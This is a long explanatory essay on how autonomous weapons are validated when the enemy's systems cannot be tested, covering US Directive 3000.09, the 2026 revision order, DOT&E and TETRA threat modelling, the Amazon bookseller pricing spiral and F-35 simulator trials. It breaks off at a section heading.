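# Validating autonomous weapons against adversary systems that cannot be tested

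## Why can the enemy's system not be tested in advance?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This definition closely follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons. It includes systems that a supervisor can override. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which looks for enemy radars by their emissions and dives into the one it finds. The Harpy dates from the early 1990s. Russia's newer V2U attack drone can reportedly select and engage targets with no operator involved, even where radio control is impossible, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

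The term has no settled meaning, a problem raised in the same article, and in 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update its directive. The term is hard to define partly because the label depends on orders as well as engineering. The American arms company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can run a whole mission by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. An armed force could drop that rule without any visible change to the aircraft.

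Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about how a system behaves and judging it against stated criteria. It includes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that a system, or a model of one, is fit for its real use. Suppose a specification requires a radar-hunting drone to attack only transmitters within a certain frequency band. Engineers can verify this on a bench with a signal generator. To validate the drone, they need to know whether enemy radars will transmit in that band during a war, which the enemy decides.

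*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares weapons with nuclear power plants and spacecraft. Everyone who works on a reactor is trying to keep it safe, whereas weapons exist because of adversaries, who want them to fail.

### The missing input

A control policy is the rule, written or learned, by which a system turns what it senses into actions. When two autonomous weapons meet, the result depends on one side's control policy (call it A), the enemy's control policy (B) and the environment (E), which covers weather, terrain, bystanders and everything else:

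outcome = F(A, B, E)

The developers of A cannot test it against the enemy's system, B, because they do not have B. They can run A as often as they like, and they can sample the environment, E, by flying in rain or over water, though never completely. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles, as Scharre recounts.

So they put a stand-in, S, in its place: a target drone, a simulated opponent, perhaps a copy of their own weapon. They want to know p(A, B), the chance of a bad outcome against the real enemy across the environments that matter. Their tests give them an estimate of p(A, S). The error then splits in two:

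estimate − p(A, B) = [estimate − p(A, S)] + [p(A, S) − p(A, B)]

The left-hand bracket is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as testers add trials. The right-hand bracket depends on how far the stand-in differs from the enemy's system in ways that matter. More trials do not reduce it, and testers cannot determine its size from the test data alone. For example, a thousand successful intercepts of a target that flies straight are weak evidence that the weapon can hit one that swerves.

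Interaction risk is the risk that two sides' systems, A and B, jointly produce a harmful outcome, even if each works as designed. Because the risk depends on both systems, testing A alone cannot measure it.

### Secrecy, change and choice

Armed forces hide B on purpose. They often keep some of their equipment's ways of operating, called wartime reserve modes, unused until war starts. The official American definition covers characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, communications, navigation aids, threat recognition, weapons and countermeasures. These help in battle if opposing commanders do not know of them or misunderstand them before they are first used. An enemy who learned of them in advance could exploit or neutralize them. A radar crew might spend years of exercises on one set of frequencies and switch to another on the first night of a war. An observer who had recorded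 every exercise would have an accurate record of the wrong behavior. This is worse than a gap in the data, because the observer may not know that anything is missing.

Software makes a reserve mode easier to hide. Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may look identical from the outside, and that the only difference could be a checkbox on a screen. Similarly, a reserve mode could be a second control policy stored in a machine that foreign observers have watched for years.

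Even if a spy stole a complete copy of B, it would describe the enemy's software only as it was on the day of the theft, and the enemy may change that software later. The US directive requires tests to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and a developer should expect rivals to want the same of their weapons. Weapons that learn in service would change even without an update. These changes may have nothing to do with the weapon under test, since the enemy may be fixing a bug or adapting to a third country's drones.

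The enemy can also choose B in response to A. An opponent who discovers a weakness in A will look for ways to exploit it, whereas the weather does not respond to a drone's weaknesses. B becomes a function of A, and A's average result against plausible enemies matters less than its result against an enemy who has studied it and chosen B accordingly. For example, radar crews who know how a Harpy finds its targets can switch off their transmitters. Scharre calls the exploitation of predictable behavior "behavioral hacking", and it requires no access to the weapon's code.

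According to Scharre, keeping control of an autonomous system depends partly on how accurately the operator can predict what it will do. But if operators can predict a weapon's behavior, the enemy may be able to as well. Espionage does little to help testers, because the enemy may not develop a response to a new weapon until after encountering it.

### Two booksellers

A case from online retail shows how much can depend on the missing policy. In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how he watched the page and worked out what the two sellers' pricing programs were doing.

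Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to undercut bordeebook slightly. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order, and needed a margin because it would then have to buy the book elsewhere.

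Multiplying 0.9983 by 1.270589 gives about 1.268, so each full round raised both prices by nearly 27 percent, and they doubled about every three days. On Eisen's second day of watching, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57. After eight more rounds, it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, which reflects the same multiplier of 1.270589.

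Now suppose that either seller had tested its program before using it.

| Program under test | Opponent in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| profnath's | a rival whose price stays at $100 | settles at $99.83 |
| bordeebook's | a rival whose price stays at $100 | settles at $127.06 |
| profnath's | a copy of itself | prices fall by about 0.3 percent a round |
| profnath's | bordeebook's | prices rise by about 27 percent a round |

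Each pricing rule looks harmless when tested against any fixed price. Testing against a copy of one's own program, the most convenient opponent, is more troubling. In such a test, profnath's programmers would have seen prices drift slowly downward, when the two sellers' rules together pushed them up. Studying 0.9983 more closely could not have corrected this error, because the direction also depended on the other seller's multiplier, which they did not have.

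The booksellers' problem was easier than the weapon testers' in some ways. Amazon posts prices publicly and both pricing rules stayed constant, so an outsider could reconstruct them within days. Neither seller was trying to ruin the other, although Eisen and the people he talked to immediately began thinking of ways to exploit such predictable pricing. Eisen notes that neither program had a built-in sanity check. A ceiling of a few hundred dollars in profnath's program would have stopped the spiral whatever rule bordeebook used, since bordeebook's price followed profnath's. A bookseller loses nothing by refusing to ask a million dollars for a textbook, but a weapon that holds back beyond some limit may give the enemy an opening.

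### What secrecy hides and what complexity hides

Altmann and Sauer, who argue for a preventive ban on autonomous weapons, cite the booksellers along with the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading helped send stock prices plunging within minutes. They worry about a political crisis in which two rivals have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. The control software would have a split second to react to signs of an attack. Sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side or a malfunction could start the shooting. They write that such interactions "could not be tested or trained for beforehand".

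The paper attributes this to the nature of military conflict. That probably means secrecy, though the paper doesn't mention it, and the fact that rivals do not rehearse their crises with each other. The paper also says it is technically impossible to foresee all the possible outcomes, which is a separate problem of complexity that would remain even without secrecy.

In 2016 the US military demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones. If each drone could be in only two states, say searching or evading, the swarm would have 2^103 possible configurations, or about 10^31. Two such swarms facing each other would have about 10^62. Real drones also vary in position, speed and sensor readings. Scharre argues that autonomous systems in general have too many possible interactions, both internally and with their surroundings, for anyone to verify their behavior under all conditions. He makes a separate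 point about secrecy, that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms.

Complexity and missing information are separate obstacles to testing. If the enemy published its source code, engineers could run both swarms against each other in a simulator for months. They would cover only a minute fraction of the cases, but they would be drawing from the right set, so they could make statistical statements about the pair that will actually meet. More computing power or a simpler design would help. The booksellers are the opposite case. Their interaction is simple enough to predict with one multiplication, but this requires knowing both multipliers, and no amount of computing can make up for a missing one. Information about the other side would help there, as would a limit that holds whatever the other side does.

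Altmann and Sauer's claim is right about the real pairing of A and B. Each government keeps its own system secret from the other, so the two will probably first run together in a crisis or a war. But the claim goes too far if it is applied to testing in general, because testers can run A against many guesses at B. They may find properties of A that hold against a wide range of opponents, as a price ceiling would have done for the booksellers. The booksellers' case doesn't support the broader claim either. As far as Eisen could tell, nobody was paying attention to what the programs did, and a seller could have found the problem on paper by asking "what if the other price follows mine?"

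### Two kinds of bad outcome

A "bad outcome" can mean that the weapon stops working, or that it uses force nobody intended. For example, an enemy might set out cheap transmitters as decoys for a radar-hunting drone. If the drone destroys itself attacking a transmitter in an empty field, its owner loses the drone and the real radar keeps running. If the transmitter is next to an occupied house, the same error may kill the people inside.

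The directive distinguishes "failures" from "unintended engagements," though the two overlap. A failure is a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The listed causes include coding errors and human mistakes as well as jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The Department of Defense adds that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, so a weapon that never attacks anything does not qualify.

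An enemy wants the weapon to stop working and will use money and ingenuity to disable it. Its incentives regarding unintended force are less clear. It might try to provoke such force by tricking the weapon into firing on its own side, but in a crisis both governments may badly want to avoid it. Leys writes that it is impossible to know in advance how autonomous weapons will play a game of Chicken, and quotes Scharre's case of a weapon that attacks a legitimate enemy target when its operator wanted no engagement. This can happen without a malfunction if the weapon's control policy meets a situation that its designers did not foresee and that the enemy's control policy helped to create.

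The scale of the harm also differs. When a drone misses, only that drone is lost. In Scharre's extreme case, a weapon keeps engaging the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and others of the same type do the same because they share the flaw. Testers therefore have to count misses and attacks on the wrong targets separately, because a 90 percent hit rate against a target drone does not show where the other shots went.

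## What must be shown before an autonomous weapon is approved?

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it fits one of a few exemptions. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

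Testing must, above all, give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers therefore cannot rely on a target drone that flies straight, but they need not test against countermeasures that no enemy could manage. Somebody has to judge what an enemy could manage, and intelligence officers know least about the equipment that an enemy hides most carefully. For example, a mode that the enemy reserves for wartime may seem impracticable until it is first used.

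The directive sets no minimum hit rate and no maximum rate of unintended engagements. It requires the evidence to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon with a large warhead presumably needs more evidence than one with a small warhead. The directive lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the research priorities that the under secretary for research oversees, which suggests that the department had no general thresholds in 2023.

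Testers can check one of the requirements without knowing much about the enemy. The weapon must finish its engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or ask the operator for more input. Making a drone stop hunting after 20 minutes limits the damage it can do, whatever the enemy's software does, and engineers can test the timer without access to that software. A limit on area is less secure, because the drone has to know where it is and an enemy can fake satellite navigation signals. Neither limit prevents the drone from attacking the wrong target within the permitted time and area.

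The department also requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which could cover interaction risk, but the directive gives no method for this analysis. It treats the enemy as a source of countermeasures such as jamming and decoys, and does not separately require evidence of what happens when an enemy's autonomous weapon reacts to the American one.

### Exemptions and secrecy

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still be tested. The main exemption covers human-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. These weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people. The exemption exists because a missile seconds away leaves no time for deliberation and has nobody on board.

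A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles. If both sides sent out drones with armed escorts, the American escorts could go into service without senior review, even though they would be reacting almost entirely to other machines. A supervisor may help, but only if the exchange is slow enough for a person to follow. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

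Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department was still saying little about its use of the directive. So there is no public record of what reviewers have accepted as sufficient confidence, or of which enemies they considered.

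### When an approved weapon needs new tests

Approval does not settle the matter for good. The Department of Defense requires more evidence when certain things change:

| What changes | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| The weapon's own software, after its first operational test | Tests that critical safety features still work |
| The weapon gains a new operating state, such as a new search mode | Extra tests of its behavior in that state, as the operational test office directs |
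| The ways in which the weapon can move from one state to another | Possibly a new operational test of the whole system |
| The countermeasures expected from enemies, if they now differ substantially from those in the approval | A new senior review before development and again before fielding |

The last row explicitly makes approval depend on an assessment of the enemy. If intelligence officers learn that a rival has started surrounding its radars with decoys, a radar-hunting drone may need another review. The department also wants each weapon's owner to monitor for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing.

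The word "expected" is a problem because a reserve mode hidden in a rival's drones doesn't change what the Americans expect, so it triggers no new review. The directive's requirement for quick reprogramming helps only after the first bad encounter, and only if the weapon's owner survives it and can tell what went wrong.

### The 2026 revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed an order to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes. No news report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, so it is unknown whether the testing clauses have changed. The 2023 text remains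 the latest public version.

The White House memorandum calls for an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. Taken literally, this is more demanding than the 2023 wording about realistic and practicable countermeasures.

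One clause requires the national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. No tester could guarantee this. A contract can forbid a supplier to switch off its software, but it cannot stop an enemy from jamming the system. The drafters probably had suppliers in mind. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

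Two other provisions deal more directly with the lack of enemy systems to test against. The White House told the intelligence agencies to give priority to collecting and analyzing foreign AI technology, which could improve testers' guesses about those systems. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standardized testing methods for AI in national security. Standard methods would make results easier to compare between programs, but they would not make the stand-ins for enemy systems more realistic. If every program used the same inaccurate stand-in, they would all share the error.

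Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that 90 days might be too short to analyze how the changes would affect American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also pointed out that the United States could lose the right to use bases or airspace in other countries after an incident, which gives adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. If he is right, some adversaries would rather redirect an American weapon to the wrong target than make it miss.

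### How much can tests cover?

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, to find out what it can do and where it breaks. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the number of possible interactions between an autonomous system and the world as "unmanageably large", which makes comprehensive testing effectively impossible.

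If testers describe a mission by twelve factors, such as light, wind, terrain, the number of bystanders, the strength of enemy jamming and the number of decoys, and allow ten settings for each, there are a trillion (10^12) possible combinations. A hundred test flights would cover one in ten billion of them. A computer cluster that simulated a million missions a second would cover them all in about twelve days, and the guidebook mentions simulations that examine trillions of scenarios.

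Simulation covers many circumstances by making simplifying assumptions that reduce accuracy. The most accurate tests, which use real equipment in realistic exercises, are slow, expensive and few. The guidebook therefore recommends using cheap tests to decide where to run expensive ones. Testers start with a single component, such as a camera and the software that detects targets in its images, and run large batches of cheap experiments to find roughly where it works and where it fails. They then drop the conditions in which they already know it will fail or easily succeed, and run the expensive tests near the boundary between success and failure. Later they test larger assemblies, then complete vehicles, and finally teams of vehicles.

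Using early experiments to decide which conditions to drop is a sensible way to spend a limited budget when testing against nature. It is riskier when testing against an enemy, because the experiments contain the testers' own version of that enemy. Suppose that in simulation a drone easily tells real radars from decoys in clear weather over open ground, so testers drop that condition and concentrate on rain and forests. If the real enemy has a better decoy, the drone may fail in clear weather, which nobody tested in the field. Keeping a few expensive tests for conditions that look easy would reduce this risk somewhat, but testers would learn less about the conditions that look hard.

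More simulation does not solve this either. Adding an eleventh setting to the decoy factor to represent the enemy's actual decoy would enlarge the set by only a tenth, but testers do not know that decoy's characteristics.

The department recommends combining several kinds of evidence because no single method is enough. Simulation, formal mathematical analysis, range tests and monitoring in service should all feed into an assurance case, a structured argument that links test evidence to a claim about the system in service. An assurance case is useful because it can include explicit assumptions about the enemy, which a reviewer can then dispute. But if the simulation, the mathematics and the range tests all rely on the same intelligence estimate, combining them adds less than it may seem to, because they can agree with each other and all be wrong. The guidebook does not guarantee that its methods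 are sufficient.

### The independent test office

In an operational test, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange. The test ranges often have too few realistic stand-ins for enemy equipment. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate weapons they wanted to buy. The office approves the operational test plans of major programs and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress.

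Directive 3000.09 also requires it to oversee standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, evaluate whether the weapons in its charge have met those standards under conditions that include enemy action, and set standards for collecting data after fielding.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the services and commands had their own test organizations. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, replied that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programs and that troops could end up with flawed weapons.

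Independence matters most where a test result depends on a judgment call, such as the choice of a stand-in for the enemy system. The services do most of the testing themselves, as Hegseth says, and a service that wants its drone approved has reasons to accept a target that does not swerve. Someone without a stake in the program needs enough time to object. The office's duties under the directive come partly from policy rather than statute, which makes them easier to drop.

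On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon restricted access to 25 years of the office's reports. There is a reasonable argument for keeping them from rivals, because a description of the conditions in which a weapon failed would help anyone designing a countermeasure. But the restriction also prevents researchers, journalists and most of the public from comparing what testers predicted with what later happened in combat, which is one of the few ways to learn how far stand-ins have differed from real enemies.

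The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found weaknesses in the wider system. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a news account of a GAO report with 13 recommendations, reports that the Pentagon's test policies were not fully consistent with leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly as a design develops. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, published in October 2026, of officials on ten military AI projects. Six projects had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment.

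The survey does not show that anyone broke the directive, because the ten projects include surveillance and decision-making tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage. Still, a weapon's owner would discover that an enemy had changed by monitoring the weapon in service, and the directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon is fielded.

### British policy and legal review

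Britain handles approval through general rules for military AI. The Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. Each defense organization must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks from the start. The policy implements five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The reliability principle calls for systems that perform as expected within acceptable limits, and for regular review and testing of those limits, particularly when a system learns or is used in a new context.

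Under the British policy, an enemy's new jammer would presumably count as a new context. The American directive explicitly names expected countermeasures as a ground for reopening an approval. The British policy is broader in another way, because it covers software that recommends targets to a person as well as software that attacks them. Neither government has published a figure for how well a weapon must perform against enemy systems it has never encountered.

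Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires parties to the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party and the United States is not, but the US Department of Defense has its own rules, which require a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

A legal reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, as the state anticipates it at the time of the review. The state does not have to foresee every possible misuse. A rifle's expected use is fairly easy to describe, and a soldier decides where each bullet goes. But when reviewing a radar-hunting drone, the reviewer needs test data to determine whether it can tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter in the places where commanders mean to send it.

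The legal review relies on the testers' assumptions about the enemy. If testers assumed that enemy radars stand alone in open country, a lawyer may reasonably approve the drone to attack them there. If the enemy then parks a decoy beside an apartment building, the assumption behind the approval no longer holds. The reviewer can guard against this by attaching conditions, such as restricting the drone to areas that commanders know to be free of civilians. That condition protects people whatever the enemy's decoys look like, as long as the commanders' information is right.

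## How do testers build a stand-in for an enemy system?

A threat model is a description or simulation of an enemy system, built from intelligence and used in tests. A threat surrogate is a physical stand-in, such as a target drone or a transmitter that imitates an enemy radar. In the United States, much of the work on both goes through the Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA), which DOT&E and the Defense Intelligence Agency have run together since 2000. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes it as a link between the analysts who study foreign weapons and the people who test American ones.

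### From intelligence to an accredited test

Suppose a rival fields a new air-defense radar, and a developer wants to know whether its radar-hunting drone can find and destroy the radar. Intelligence officers first record the radar's signals, photograph the truck that carries it and read whatever the manufacturer has published. Occasionally they obtain a real radar. The main error at this stage is omission, such as missing the radar's wartime reserve modes. Reviewers can catch some omissions by comparing sources, but only for threats that somebody has already noticed. In fiscal 2025 (the year to September 2025), TETRA's staff reviewed the official threat document that guides tests of American missile defenses and identified emerging threats for it to cover.

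Engineers then turn the fragments into a threat model. A simulation can't run without a value for everything the intelligence leaves open, such as how long the crew waits before switching off when a weapon approaches, so the engineers have to choose one. They may choose what they would have done themselves. A second team working from the same evidence could expose some of these guesses, because the two models would differ where the evidence is thin, although teams with the same training may well make the same guess.

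Next, intelligence specialists validate the model. TETRA oversees this step, which should establish how far the stand-in might differ from the system that troops would meet in combat. In fiscal 2025, TETRA supported 14 validation efforts, including work for the F-35 fighter and the B-21 bomber. Validators can catch programming mistakes and contradictions with the evidence. Recordings that the model's builders never used provide a stronger test, because the model has to predict them. But validators often don't have the enemy's radar either. If they compare the model with the same intelligence used to build it, a good match shows that the engineers interpreted the intelligence correctly, but not that it is complete.

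Someone then has to build the surrogate or program the simulation. Errors at this stage are the easiest to find because testers own the result and can measure it. For example, the fiscal 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that the GQM-163, a supersonic target the US Navy uses to imitate anti-ship missiles, needs to fly evasive maneuvers that it currently cannot. Fixing such an error still requires someone to pay for a better target.

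Finally, an official accredits the model or surrogate, which means accepting it as good enough for a particular test. A radar emulator might be good enough to show whether the drone's receiver picks up the signal, but useless for showing whether a real crew would escape. The typical error is to apply an accreditation too broadly, for example by citing results against one radar as evidence about its successor. Readers can detect this by comparing the accredited conditions with those in the claim, but it is harder to tell whether the official accepted too much because the program was running late.

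Errors in what testers assume about the enemy are the hardest to detect. A wrong guess about an enemy crew's habits can go unnoticed through validation, construction and accreditation, even if everyone does those steps correctly.

### Physics and decisions

A simulated radar has to reproduce both the physics of the real radar and the decisions it makes. The physics includes how strong the radar's signal is at 50 kilometers and how much of it a drone reflects. Engineers can check much of this against measurements without access to the radar, because anyone with a receiver can pick up its signal. The same physical laws also apply no matter who built the radar. For example, the echo from a small target weakens with the fourth power of distance, so halving a drone's distance makes its echo 16 times as strong.

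The radar's software and crew decide whether to dismiss that echo as a bird, track it, change frequency, switch off or fire. Outsiders see only the results of these decisions, and only in situations that arise while they are watching. A captured radar with its software intact would help, but engineers usually have to infer the rules behind them from peacetime behavior that the enemy knows others can observe.

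According to the previous year's edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, most radar emulators on American ranges and in laboratories reproduce only the signals that enemy radars send out. They leave out the processing behind those signals, including the logic that protects a radar from jamming. These "open-loop" emulators transmit the same way whatever comes back. A test against one can show whether a jammer recognized the signal and responded, but not whether a real radar would have lost its target, because the emulator isn't tracking one. DOT&E considered this a critical obstacle to testing American jammers.

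In a closed-loop model, the simulated radar tracks its target and reacts to jamming. In fiscal 2025, TETRA finished more than 50 detailed closed-loop models and helped deliver 30 new threat systems for test sites. Closed-loop models are an improvement, but engineers also have to guess more, because they must write the rule for how the simulated radar reacts.

A little arithmetic shows why a highly detailed model can still give the wrong answer. Say that a drone destroys 90 percent of the radars that keep transmitting, but only 20 percent of those that switch off when they detect it. If *q* is the share of crews that switch off, then

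success rate = 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* = 0.9 − 0.7*q*

Better physics would let engineers estimate the 90 and 20 percent figures to a decimal place, but the success rate could still be anywhere between them because the enemy decides *q*. A simulation in which crews never switch off will produce 90 percent however accurately it models the hills and the antenna. That detail may make the figure look better supported than it is.

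The problem gets worse if the enemy's equipment learns. DOT&E expects future enemy radars, jammers and other radio-spectrum systems to adapt to their surroundings, some of them with AI. TETRA is developing models of AI-driven threats for testing American electronic warfare equipment. A system that learns has no fixed *q* to estimate, so the modelers have to guess how it learns and what it will have encountered by the time the two sides meet.

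### What the testers are missing

Testers use models for whatever they cannot test live, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for validating those models continuously. But America's main rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon is developing validated, detailed models of them. For operational tests, recent electronic warfare programs for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated. DOT&E's review a year earlier reported the same number, and also that the Navy had no models of the foreign radars that provide targeting data to anti-ship missiles before launch.

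Many stand-ins already exist. TETRA keeps a database of more than 2,000 models, targets, surrogates and pieces of foreign equipment, alongside about 3,380 threats. But a tester needs one that represents the right enemy system, in the respects that matter to the test, to a standard that an official will accept.

DOT&E's fiscal 2025 list of needs includes these physical stand-ins:

| Enemy system | What testers need |
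|---|---|
| Diesel-electric submarine | A moving target that accurately represents one |
| A submarine's defenses against torpedoes | Fixed and moving stand-ins that work like foreign countermeasures |
| Fighter aircraft | Enough aircraft with modern radars and jammers to play the enemy, and full-size targets for live missiles |
| Drone swarm | Accredited stand-ins for swarming air and surface drones, to test lasers that defend ships |

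An American submarine is a poor substitute for a diesel-electric one, which is smaller, maneuvers differently, makes different sounds, and can rest on the sea floor. The Navy has also used American countermeasures in its torpedo tests, although foreign ones work differently. A torpedo good at ignoring American decoys could do well in these tests and still chase a foreign one.

The fiscal 2025 list of requested targets includes full-size stand-ins for fourth-, fifth- and sixth-generation fighters. The previous year's list stopped at the fifth. The swarm is the most difficult case for interaction risk, because its behavior depends so much on how the drones coordinate. The Navy could buy a hundred cheap drones and fly them together, but it would have to invent the control policy. If it got the policy wrong, it would be testing its lasers against a swarm with similar drones but different behavior.

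Nearly everything on the list of needs is an error that somebody has already detected, such as a submarine target of the wrong size. A mistaken belief about when an enemy swarm breaks off its attack would not appear there if nobody had noticed the mistake.

### The F-35 and its simulator

The F-35 is a piloted stealth fighter, not an autonomous weapon, but its tests show how much a good simulation can add and how long one can take to build. Between 2018 and 2021, test teams flew 89 mission trials on open-air ranges and held 75 live-weapon events. DOT&E (2024) assessed the results in a report that the Pentagon later released with heavy redactions.

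The ranges could not present modern enemy forces in realistic numbers. When F-35s defended airspace against crewed aircraft in the trials, most of the enemy aircraft were American F-16s and F/A-18s. The plan's hardest level called for four fifth-generation stealth aircraft in an enemy force of six, but only one trial included any, and those were F-35s, the same aircraft being tested. Testers were also short of aircraft in general, and in one trial they returned "killed" enemy aircraft to the fight five times.

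Testers could not fire real missiles at the pilots, so computers simulated the shots and generated the cockpit warnings. The warning software could display an incoming missile as a radar track even while the aircraft's radar was on standby. DOT&E concluded that pilots very probably got better warning than they would in combat, which sometimes shifted the outcome in the F-35's favor. It could not measure the size of this effect because safety rules forbid the necessary tests against live missiles.

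The rest of the evidence had to come from the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), at a naval air station in Maryland. F-35 pilots sit in realistic cockpits inside domed displays and fight simulated missile batteries and aircraft. Current and former American military pilots fly the enemy aircraft from similar domes, using tactics based on US intelligence assessments, so Americans imitating enemy pilots make many of the enemy's decisions in fights between crewed aircraft.

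The government took over the simulator project from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. The completion date then slipped by nearly a year every year. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from the fiscal 2021 review, attributes the delays to the government team underestimating the work needed to integrate and accredit such a complicated simulation. In May 2021 three research institutes reviewed the project and concluded that it needed more money and staff. The pandemic caused further delays, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

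Testers validated the simulator by comparing its components, and the system as a whole, with data from F-35 flight tests. This was slow. They could fly an F-35 again whenever they needed another measurement, but they could not get matching flights from the adversary's air force. The American and enemy halves of the simulated fight therefore rested on different kinds of evidence, and would have done so even after years of extra work on the American half.

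On September 1, 2023, the F-35 program's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations". It still had 65 known deficiencies against its requirements, as DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2023 records, some of them in the models of enemy systems. DOT&E examined the workarounds, judged that the tests would be adequate and approved the scored trials a week later. Pilots finished the last one on September 21. After a delay of six years, the 64 trials themselves took less than a month:

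| Mission | Trials |
|---|---|
| Attacking ground targets while fighting enemy aircraft and air defenses | 31 |
| Defending against cruise missiles | 22 |
| Defending against crewed aircraft | 11 |

By then the manufacturer had built more than 900 F-35s. The simulator's evidence was available when the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, but it came too late for most decisions about the aircraft already built.

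DOT&E judged the simulator's mission results a more credible guide to real combat than those from the open-air ranges, mainly because the simulated threats were more realistic and more numerous. It still saw a need for the ranges, because the simulator's models were not detailed enough to predict how the radar and electronic warfare equipment would perform once installed in an aircraft, and nobody could have trusted its virtual flights without data from real ones.

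The test office also said that the accreditation covered a "relatively narrow range of threats and operational conditions", and that nobody could reliably extrapolate from it to more advanced threats or harder conditions. In the cruise missile trials, which made up a third of the total, limitations prevented the team from assessing the F-35's performance from start to finish. The public version of the report describes how far the test office trusted its findings but leaves out the mission results, so outsiders can't see most of what it found.

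The trials could therefore support a claim about one configuration of the F-35 against an American estimate of certain enemy systems. That is much more than the Pentagon had in 2022. The next F-35 version due for simulator tests was still awaiting accreditation when DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* appeared in the fiscal 2025 review. The program planned to finish accreditation in early fiscal 2027, more than three years after the first.

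### What a poor stand-in is good for

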